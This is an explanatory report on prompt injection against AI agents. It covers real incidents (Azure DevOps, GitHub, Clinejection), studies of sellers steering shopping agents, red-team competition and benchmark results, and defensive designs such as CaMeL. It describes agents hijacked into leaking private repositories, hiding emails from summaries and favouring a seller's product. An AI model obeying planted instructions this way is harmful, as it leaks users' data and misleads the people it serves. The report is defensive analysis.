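Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code, tracking work and reviewing changes. Underhill reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (July 2026) that instructions hidden in the service could manipulate AI coding agents into accessing sensitive data with a developer's permissions. The agent is another confused deputy, and an attacker could gain considerable access if, for example, a senior engineer's agent reads a contractor's comment.

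Invariant Labs had shown a similar weakness in May 2025 with GitHub, the code-hosting service. A user asked an agent to look at the open issues in his public project, where anyone can post. One issue contained instructions that led the agent to read his private projects and publish details from them in the public one. The agent used GitHub's official MCP server, which worked as designed, but the user had given the agent a single credential covering both his public and private projects. A credential limited to the public project would have prevented the leak even if the agent had followed the instructions in the issue.

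Limiting the credential is not always enough. The developers of Cline, a popular coding agent, used Claude to sort bug reports from the public. In *Clinejection*, Khan found that the automated process inserted each report's title into Claude's prompt, so a stranger could write part of the prompt. The process had restricted permissions, and the only secret it directly exposed was a key for using Anthropic's models. But the developers had not fully separated it from more powerful systems, and Khan found a route from it to the system that published Cline's official releases. If an attacker had used that route, Cline's users would have received the attacker's code as a normal update from a supplier they trusted.

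### Providers that promote their own products

The supplier in the Alibaba Cloud case wanted information, but a hotel or software company is more likely to want a sale. A personal agent that compares products has to read sellers' descriptions of them.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests how much a seller can gain by addressing a proactive agent, one that suggests things without waiting for a request. The seller in the experiment could edit only the text attached to its own product. It knew nothing about the user and could not change the product's listed facts, the agent's permissions or the user's instructions. The seller used its text to give the agent three general directions: keep the product at the centre of the comparison, connect it to what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps.

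The agent supplied the personal details itself. It was allowed to read the user's preferences and history, so it could work out why the product might suit him and tell him. The seller benefited from this private information without receiving it.

The researchers created 144 test cases from 24 task types, each with two user profiles and three levels of difficulty. Every case offered three products. The seller's product always met the user's basic requirements. It was better than its rivals in a third of the cases, involved trade-offs in another third, and was worse in quality and cost in the rest. GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six other models or copies of GPT-5 played the users. The researchers ran each case once with neutral seller text and once with the injected directions, and counted how often the simulated user explicitly chose the seller's product.

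| Test environment | Where the agent found the user's details | Average rise in choices of the seller's product |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | Notes on the user's device | 77.4 percentage points |
| TGL | Context chosen by a system that also decides whether to speak | 47.0 percentage points |
| ProPerSim | Memories of earlier interactions | 33.7 percentage points |

The rate rose in all 18 combinations of environment and simulated user. Users in the first row must have chosen the product less than a quarter of the time, on average, when the seller's text was neutral, because no rate can exceed 100%. The smaller rise in TGL may be partly because the agent sometimes stayed silent, which the researchers counted as no choice. They also replayed proposals with parts changed and found that an accurate link between the product and the user mattered more than extra detail.

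These effects are very large, but every user was a language model, and the researchers say the rates do not measure effects on real people. People spending their own money may be harder to persuade than models playing them. But they may also never look at the rival products, since they use an agent to avoid doing that. GPT-5 was more than a year old at the time of the study, and newer assistants may resist better. In longer conversations, the seller's goal continued to shape how the agent answered objections, even in some cases where the user never agreed.

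Protections against data theft don't work well here. No private data leaves, so restrictions on outgoing requests have nothing to block. The agent stays within its permissions, and asking the user for confirmation doesn't help much once they have been persuaded. The recommendation may even be completely accurate, which makes it hard to distinguish from honest advice.

Wang and colleagues identify the same fault as in the Alibaba Cloud case, where someone allowed to publish text could also direct another person's agent without being entitled to. A shopping service could reduce this risk by giving the agent only prices, measurements and other facts in fixed fields, with no free text from sellers. Sellers would then have had no field in which to enter the instructions injected in the experiment. However, the agent would lose the descriptions that explain what a product is like to use, and a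 seller could still enter false facts.

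## How often attacks succeed against current models

Some companies now publish how often prompt injection works on the AI agents they sell. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A 1% rate does not by itself show that an agent is safe enough to connect to a mailbox.

The same injection can fail several times against a language model and then work, and a small change of wording can alter the result. Ordinary software is more predictable. A web form that rejects a known SQL injection will keep rejecting it unless somebody changes the code. An injection test on a language model therefore measures how one set of attacks fared against that model. Attackers with more skill or time may do much better.

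### The Gray Swan competition

Much of the public evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, in which authorized participants attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, without knowing which model was which. The UK AI Security Institute and several of the models' developers sponsored the competition.

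In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary task, and the attacker wrote one piece of content that the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. In one scenario, a user asked for his urgent emails, and the attacker tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios the attack also had to stay hidden, so a language model checked whether the agent's reply revealed it to the user.

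Participants succeeded in 8,648 attack attempts, or 3.2% of the total. Every model failed against some attacks, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates overstate the risk in one way, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, which a real attacker seldom would. But they understate the risk of data theft, because an attack counted only if it stayed hidden from the user, and telling the user afterwards does little good once the data has been sent. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, which excludes attempts where it revealed what it had done. The total also includes practice attempts that participants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 they did submit, 12.8% succeeded.

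For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so some of these successes were the same attack with a few words changed, and the trend does not show that the supply of weaknesses is endless. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks on weak models would make a strong model look invulnerable.

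### The benchmark and its results

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026 and turns the successful attacks into a benchmark, a fixed test that it can run on newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results from a version with 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks for it that had worked on many models, then measured how often an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts:

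| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest from another company | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | 24% to 53% |

On a single attempt, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 0.4% of the time against Opus 5. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a computer through the screen, where the attack success rate with 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

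Only five attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs, so its true single-attempt rate could be anywhere from a third of the measured rate to more than twice that rate. Even the top of that range is well below the rate for Opus 5, so the improvement is probably real.

Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special defences against injection. It tested the publicly available versions of other companies' models, which may include such defences, so this difference probably doesn't favour Claude. Anthropic also excluded every model that had been a target in the competitions behind the benchmark, because participants tailor their attacks to the models they are attacking. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that none of the 1,804 attacks was written for Fable 5.1. The 1.0% figure therefore applies to an attacker who tries existing attacks on other models and doesn't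 adapt to the responses.

The score also changes with the test. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 when given 15 attempts. By September, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Between the two runs, the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and gained 670 attacks. The September run was also the first in which some requests went to an older substitute model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise. A rival that scored 4% in September would look worse than Opus 5 if compared with its July score, even though it did better than Opus 5 on the same test.

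Results like these also go out of date quickly. Fable 5.2 succeeded Fable 5.1 on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that by autumn, attacks from the competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. When the best models almost never fail a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them or show how they would handle new attacks.

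### An attacker that adapts

Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves by trial and error. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then had it attack the newer models 200 times in each of the same scenarios.

Fable 5.1 followed the planted instruction in 9.26% of these attempts, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Prompt injection probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. With the probes switched on, the rate fell to 2.05%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt fell to 18.

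Gray Swan has since built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of successful attempts, with the number of scenarios broken (out of 40) in brackets. All the models used extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts.

| Model | Original Shade | Original Shade, with probes | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
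|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90% because Gray Swan had improved the attacker, Shade. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the original Shade but worse against the stronger version, so a buyer could not tell from either test alone which model is more robust.

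Against the stronger Shade, the probes stopped about four-fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but only about a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. They hardly reduced the number of scenarios that Shade eventually broke. They would help a lot against an attacker who gets one or two attempts, but much less against one who can keep trying until a file leaks.

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model, because Shade trained on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and 200 attempts on one target might attract attention. The absolute rates are a poor predictor of how often real attacks would succeed, but they show that the weaknesses exist and that automated search can find them.

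#### The substitute model

All the successful attacks in the coding tests of Fable 5.1 worked on Opus 4.8, an older model that can answer when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1. Anthropic runs these classifiers to detect requests to misuse its most capable models for hacking. In the test with the original Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369, with no successful attacks. None of the 2,826 attacks that reached Fable 5.1 from the stronger Shade succeeded either.

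If Fable 5.1 had been as vulnerable as its substitute, Opus 4.8, about 36 of the 369 attacks should have worked. The classifiers may have diverted the more dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but Fable 5.1 seems far more robust in coding than its published rate suggests.

Customers are still at risk because they get whichever model answers. A safeguard meant to stop users from misusing the model exposed those users to attacks by outsiders. Testing Fable 5.1 without its substitute would have missed the problem. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

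The tests can also contain mistakes. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled as having no extended thinking in earlier system cards had in fact used it. In the corrected results, extended thinking doesn't always help. Against the stronger Shade, it cut the attack success rate for Sonnet 5 from 40.30% to 19.47%, but Opus 5 did slightly worse with it.

### What an average hides

If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, a scenario survives n attempts with probability

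(1 − p)^n

For Fable 5.1 and the original Shade, p is 0.0926 and n is 200, so the formula gives each scenario about a four in a billion chance of surviving, but nine of the 40 survived. With probes, p is 0.0205 and the chance is 1.6%, so fewer than one of the 40 scenarios should have survived, but 22 did.

Most likely, some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If the nine scenarios where every attack failed carried no risk, the average success rate in the other 31 would be about 12%. Shade's attempts at a scenario may also have been similar to each other, so that many failed for the same reason. Either way, 9.26% is a poor estimate of the risk in any particular deployment, because one company's agent might do a task like those that withstood 200 attempts, while another's does one where attacks almost always succeed.

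The average is more useful for estimating the damage from an email sent to many people. The expected number of compromised agents is

N × r × p

where N is the number of recipients, r is the share whose agents read the email, and p is the chance that an agent which reads it does what the attacker wants. Suppose that 10,000 people receive the email and all of their agents read it:

| Assumed value of p | Where the rate comes from | Expected number of compromised agents |
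|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Fable 5.1, one attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark | 10 |
| 0.4% | Opus 5, one attempt on the same benchmark | 40 |
| 2.05% | Fable 5.1 with probes, original Shade | 205 |
| 9.26% | Fable 5.1 without probes, original Shade | 926 |
| 50% | An attack that has already worked on the same model | 5,000 |

The Shade rates come from coding tasks, so here they only illustrate the scale. The last row is based on the competition. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An average success rate over all attempts therefore understates how often an attacker can succeed if he tests his email before sending it.

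The expected number is correct even if the agents tend to fail together, but the range of likely outcomes is then much wider. At 0.1%, every such email might compromise about ten agents, or 99 emails in 100 might compromise none and the remaining one a thousand. The second pattern is more dangerous because a company could go several months without a compromise and have no hint of what a successful email could do.

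A mass mailing is easier for a mail provider to find and block than an email written for one finance director, because it leaves thousands of copies of the attack instead of one. The provider may block the mailing before most agents have read it.

### Why fixed tests mislead

The best-known early benchmark is AgentDojo, made public in 2024. An agent does everyday tasks with simple tools, and one tool result contains prewritten text instructing it to do something malicious. Researchers count how often the agent obeys. They can also count how many of the user's tasks it still completes, which exposes defences that work by making the agent refuse everything.

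AgentDojo made it possible to compare defences on the same tasks. But its standard attacks are public and never change, so a developer can build a defence that recognises them without making the agent better at ignoring outside instructions in general. According to Kurakin and colleagues, these attacks had stopped working on new leading models by the second half of 2025. That October, Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, many of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

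To test whether the latest models had overcome this, Kurakin and colleagues created 100 new scenarios in which the attacker's goal was unrelated to the user's task but not necessarily harmful. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record some blood pressure readings. A harmless goal tests whether a model follows instructions in tool results, since a model that does might still recognise theft and refuse to send out passwords.

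The attacker was a group of cooperating AI agents with up to 320 attempts per scenario. When all of them ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, they succeeded against every model tested:

| Model under attack | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts | Scenarios broken within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
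| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They do well on tests of general ability, so capable models do not necessarily resist attacks well.

Gemini 4 Argon resisted almost every attack within 150 attempts when the attacker used a weaker model, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that had tested it only with previous-generation attacker models could easily have concluded that it was immune.

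These rates don't predict how often attackers would succeed in stealing data. Google DeepMind switched off the defences that normally surround its Gemini models, and it may be easier to trick a model into doing something harmless than into stealing data. The study also didn't test any Claude or OpenAI models. But the harmless goals still matter for security, because several innocent-looking actions can add up to a harmful one.

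### Training models to resist

Developers use successful attacks in adversarial training, which teaches the model to ignore them. More attacks seem likely to make better training material.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November study in which the opposite happened. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each tool's attacks, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

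The copy with more training attacks did worse. The most effective of the new attacks hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) and the other copy in 11 (27.5%). The researchers think PISmith's larger collection contained the same few tricks in thousands of wordings.

A difference of eight tasks could be partly luck, and the researchers had picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. But the larger collection gave weaker protection in three of the study's four setups, and *AutoPI* (2026) cites a similar result from another team. That team added many automatically generated attacks, most of them based on two templates, to a model's training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. *AutoPI* also cites a case in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden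 in text the user had pasted.

The number of attacks a vendor has trained on is weak evidence of security unless the vendor also says how many different techniques those attacks used. The same is true of a filter's success rate. *AutoPI* compared three published defences. The one that lowered the attack success rate most removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, and none of the three reduced the number of techniques that worked.

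Better training can make agents harder to attack, though. A system from the November study's team rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, and the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Attackers that kept rewriting their text for about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

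*SecPO* (2026), published in October, also reports progress against adaptive attackers. With the same number of attempts, an attacker found much more effective injections against models trained with a standard method than against models trained with the paper's new method. After the 30th training step, the attacker struggled against the models trained with the new method. This comparison took place during training, so it doesn't show how well a finished model would resist an attacker with new techniques.

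### Whether the problem is nearly solved

The best scores have improved quickly, which is one reason for optimism. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that an attacker with ten attempts beat that model 33.6% of the time on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The ten-attempt figure for Fable 5.1 in September was 0.7%. The change is just as large for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In February, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt worked on Opus 4.6 17.8% of the time without safeguards. In September, two attempts out of 2,800 worked on Fable 5.1. The tests changed in between, so exact comparisons are impossible, but easier tests probably don't account for all of the improvement.

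Browser agents have the most impressive result. The Decoder reported in July that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic published results from 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each:

| Model | Scenarios broken without safeguards | Scenarios broken with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2 | 0 |
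| Fable 5 | 18 | 1 |

Auto mode combines the prompt injection probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past the model, the probes and the classifier. Another argument for optimism is that most laboratory attackers have advantages that criminals lack, such as a full view of the agent's task.

A score of zero does not rule out successful attacks. If the true rate were one scenario in 50, a test of 129 scenarios would still record no successes about 7% of the time. More importantly, the attacks in the September test were written against an older model, Opus 4.7, so nobody had tailored them to the newer models or to auto mode. In February, VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 had also scored zero in a coding environment, resisting all 200 attempts, but by September the stronger Shade was succeeding in nearly every coding scenario.

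OpenAI expressed doubt in December 2025 that prompt injection will ever be fully solved. Tech Times' *AI Agent Security Hits Its Reckoning* (2026) reported that OWASP reached a similar view in June. Kurakin and colleagues call the problem "quite far from solved" and advise against relying on the model's training alone.

Much of the disagreement is about what "solved" would mean. Attackers who copy known text and try it once now rarely succeed against the best models, and most attackers today probably work this way. The published results don't support the claim that any model is secure by itself against someone who can practise on the same assistant for days. The main unknown is how many attempts such an attacker gets. Anthropic expects repeated attempts to raise the risk of detection. That is plausible when they all target one company, but less so when the attacker practises on his own account,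 because the vendor then has to pick him out from millions of ordinary users.

The other open question is whether models become harder to attack faster than they become better at attacking. The results from Kurakin and colleagues allow a rough check, because they used each Gemini model both as the attacker and as the target:

| Gemini model attacking itself | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts |
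|---|---|
| 3.6 Flash | 83% |
| 3.7 Flash | 18% |
| 3.8 Flash | 27% |
| 4 Argon | 13% |

After a big improvement between Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, models' abilities to attack and to defend have grown at about the same pace. With only 100 scenarios, the later differences are too small to show a trend. But models that stay in use fall behind newer attackers. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 18% of scenarios to an attacker of its own generation and 69% to Gemini 4 Argon, so a company that tested its agent and then left it unchanged would have become much less secure.

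Most of these figures also come from simulated tasks, often with some defences switched off, whereas real attackers face finished products. Gray Swan has begun to test finished products too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bug bounty, sponsored by several AI companies, for indirect prompt injections that work on agents as customers use them.

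## CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from decisions

No current model reliably resists an attacker who can test attacks on it repeatedly. If an agent can be secure only when its model cannot be fooled, nobody should give an agent access to private data yet.

Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a Google DeepMind paper from March 2025. They assumed that an attacker can fool any model that reads his text, so they designed the software around the model to limit what he gains by it.

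### The two-model pattern

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes splitting an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the two models.

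Suppose a user asks for a summary of his latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes one, which the controller stores as VAR2 and shows to the user. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which has the tools. The privileged model can receive a quarantined model's answer only if software has checked that it is harmless, for example that it is one of a fixed list of categories.

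Willison himself called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out a gap in the design that he hadn't noticed.

### Control flow and data flow

An agent's control flow is the choice and order of its tool calls. Its data flow is how values move between those calls, such as an address passed from a file to the email tool. The two-model pattern protects the control flow, but the quarantined model still supplies some of the values, and an attacker who manipulates that model can choose them.

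Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces the example that Debenedetti and colleagues used to show this. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. The program finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and emails it.
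2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the privileged model.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model with narrow questions and a required format for each answer. The model returns an email address and a document name.
4. The interpreter fetches the document with that name.
5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks a policy. Depending on the result, it sends the email, blocks it or asks the user.

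Throughout the run, the interpreter attaches a record to each value. These records are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), they show where the value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* describes the policies as Python functions that check a proposed tool call and its records, then return "allow" or "deny". A value inherits the records of everything that went into it. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as no more trustworthy than the notes.

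This is a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which software labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the usual rules. Anything that derives partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then the people who may read something derived from both x and y are

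R(x) ∩ R(y)

If Ana, Bob and Chloe may read one file, and Bob, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Bob and Chloe may receive a summary of both. A policy can then allow an email only if every recipient may read everything in it.

Suppose the agent's email tool has that policy, Bob already has permission to read the document, and an attacker has edited the meeting notes:

| What the attacker puts in the notes | Result with the two-model pattern | Result with CaMeL |
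|---|---|---|
| An instruction to forward the user's inbox | Nothing, because the privileged model never reads it | Nothing, for the same reason |
| His own address in place of Bob's | The attacker receives the document | The interpreter stops the email, because the attacker may not read the document |
| The name of a different document that Bob may read | Bob receives the wrong document | Bob receives the wrong document |

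In the last case, the false value satisfies the policy. The interpreter can establish that Bob may read a document, but not that he asked for it. If the attacker substitutes an old price list, Bob may act on the wrong prices. A stricter policy could reject any document name that comes from the notes, but the user told the agent to look there, so the policy would also interrupt the user on every legitimate request.

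The split can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model would then not see the notes or the document.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means the agent makes only the tool calls in a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a new branch. Rewording a planted instruction therefore doesn't help the attacker, however many times he tries. CaMeL also checks every tool call against a policy that restricts data flow.

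Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined how much each part contributes. They reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday tasks with planted instructions, and paired each task with nine attacks, for 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file that a sensible plan for the user's task would never include, so the plan alone should block it. In the other 47, the plan could already include what the attacker needed, such as a payment.

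Five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the policy checks switched off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. Fixing the plan in advance evidently provided most of the protection, but AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to give the agent orders, so they hardly test the policies against the false values they are meant to catch.

Two of the five successes came from a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that would run whichever tool the file named. This let whoever had written the file determine the control flow, and only a policy could then stop an attack.

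The guarantees depend on the user, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy, which Kolluri and colleagues list as assumptions of designs of this kind. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the privileged model treats it as the user's own words. A malicious tool description, like the one Invariant Labs attached to a calculator, would also reach the privileged model. CaMeL would also have accepted the forged click in Claude for Chrome, because the request appeared to come from the user.

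The labels and the interpreter also have to be correct, and Garby and colleagues found mistakes in CaMeL's interpreter:

- A secret can determine whether the program changes some other value. If the program skips the change, the interpreter doesn't label that value as secret, even though it now reveals something about the secret.
- Inserting untrusted text into a longer piece of text can make the result count as trusted.
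- When a run fails, software outside the interpreter tries again. Whether a policy blocked the run can depend on a secret, so enough repetitions could reveal the secret one bit at a time.

An attacker doesn't write the program, so he can usually exploit these flaws only if the privileged model writes one that exposes them. The flaws are still a good reason to want proof that the interpreter's labels work as intended. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose interpreter comes with computer-checked proofs of this. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attack runs.

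In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file whose contents the attacker had replaced, and the agent did as the user asked. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation worked the same way, and CaMeL's designers consider it outside their threat model. (The other counted as a success only because of how the evaluation was scored, since the agent had merely quoted hotel reviews word for word.) Software that tracks where data came from can prevent this attack only by refusing to make any payment based on a file, and some users will want such payments.

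Even with a secure plan, the final answer can be unsafe to display. A quarantined model that read EchoLeak's email together with internal files could still have written private data into an image address, and the data would have leaked if the browser loaded the image.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) warns that researchers had tested defences of this kind mainly against fixed attacks. However, the defence tested in the paper held up against an attacker who adapted to it.

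### Simpler designs

Many agents don't need all of this machinery. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six patterns that follow the rule Willison quoted, under which untrusted input must not be able to trigger consequential actions. One is the two-model pattern. Another, in which the agent writes a program before it reads anything untrusted, is the one CaMeL uses. The other four are simpler:

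| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent cannot use what it finds to decide what to do next |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | The agent cannot change course, and an attacker can still alter the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
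| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers | The task has to split into small questions, and a malicious document can still cause a wrong answer about itself |
| Context minimisation | The harness turns the user's request into a query, then removes the request before the model writes its reply | The model cannot refer back to the details of the request |

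The last pattern applies when the user's own text may be hostile. A customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. If the harness deletes the customer's message after it has been turned into a database search, the message cannot influence the price quote.

Map-reduce suits a task like emailing this month's invoices to the accounts department. A model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included in the email, but could have done the same by sending a fake invoice.

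Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend agents that do less. That is good advice for a company with one well-defined job to automate. A chatbot that only gives customers links to their orders and settings can use an action selector and would gain little from CaMeL. A personal assistant has to handle requests its designers didn't anticipate, so CaMeL writes a new program for each request.

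### The cost in completed tasks

Narisetty and colleagues report that, in the CaMeL paper's own results, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

Later evaluations found worse results than a loss of seven percentage points, which would be worth accepting for protection this strong. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2, it completed 67% of attempts at the banking tasks without policy checks and 37.5% with them. Both figures are imprecise because each condition had only 48 attempts, but a second model's results fell even further, from 71% to 37.5%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in AgentDojo but completed only 29 of its 97 ordinary tasks, while the system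 that the paper introduces completed 59.

Both groups compared CaMeL with their own designs and may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors did. The models and policies also differed. Still, a company that adopts CaMeL should expect to lose more than seven points unless it puts considerable work into the policies.

Kolluri and colleagues object that these comparisons favor the undefended agent because it gets credit for tasks it completes by sending emails and moving money without asking anyone. A careful company would not allow this. Existing products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person to approve consequential actions, so a fairer measure is how many approvals each design needs.

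Information-flow control reduces how often an agent has to ask for approval. Kolluri and colleagues ran agents using o3-mini on the AgentDojo benchmark and counted approvals in the tasks they completed. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48 approvals per run. Adding labels and asking only when a call broke the policy reduced this to 32, with no loss in completed tasks. FIDES, a Microsoft design that also hides untrusted values from the planning model, needed 19 and completed a similar share. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent could finish 24% of the tasks and FIDES could finish 50%.

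This argument is convincing where people approve actions to guard against prompt injection, but weaker where they do so for other reasons, since a policy check doesn't detect when the model has misread the request or invented a figure.

### Who writes the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain the policies that determine which values each tool will accept, and that approval requests can wear users down. Willison is enthusiastic about CaMeL but writes that he is "deeply nervous" about any design that makes end users think about security policies, because he finds them hard himself after two decades of working on application security.

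A policy that is too strict makes the agent fail at legitimate tasks or keep interrupting the user, while one that is too loose lets the interpreter run actions that steal data.

Kolluri and colleagues reduced the interruptions with an agent called Prudentia, which tells the planning model what the policies are so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If a colleague emails ten instructions, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. On o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals and completed 73% of tasks, while FIDES needed 37 and completed 76%. But a user who approves a malicious email approves every instruction in it, so approving data needs more care than people usually give to approval prompts.

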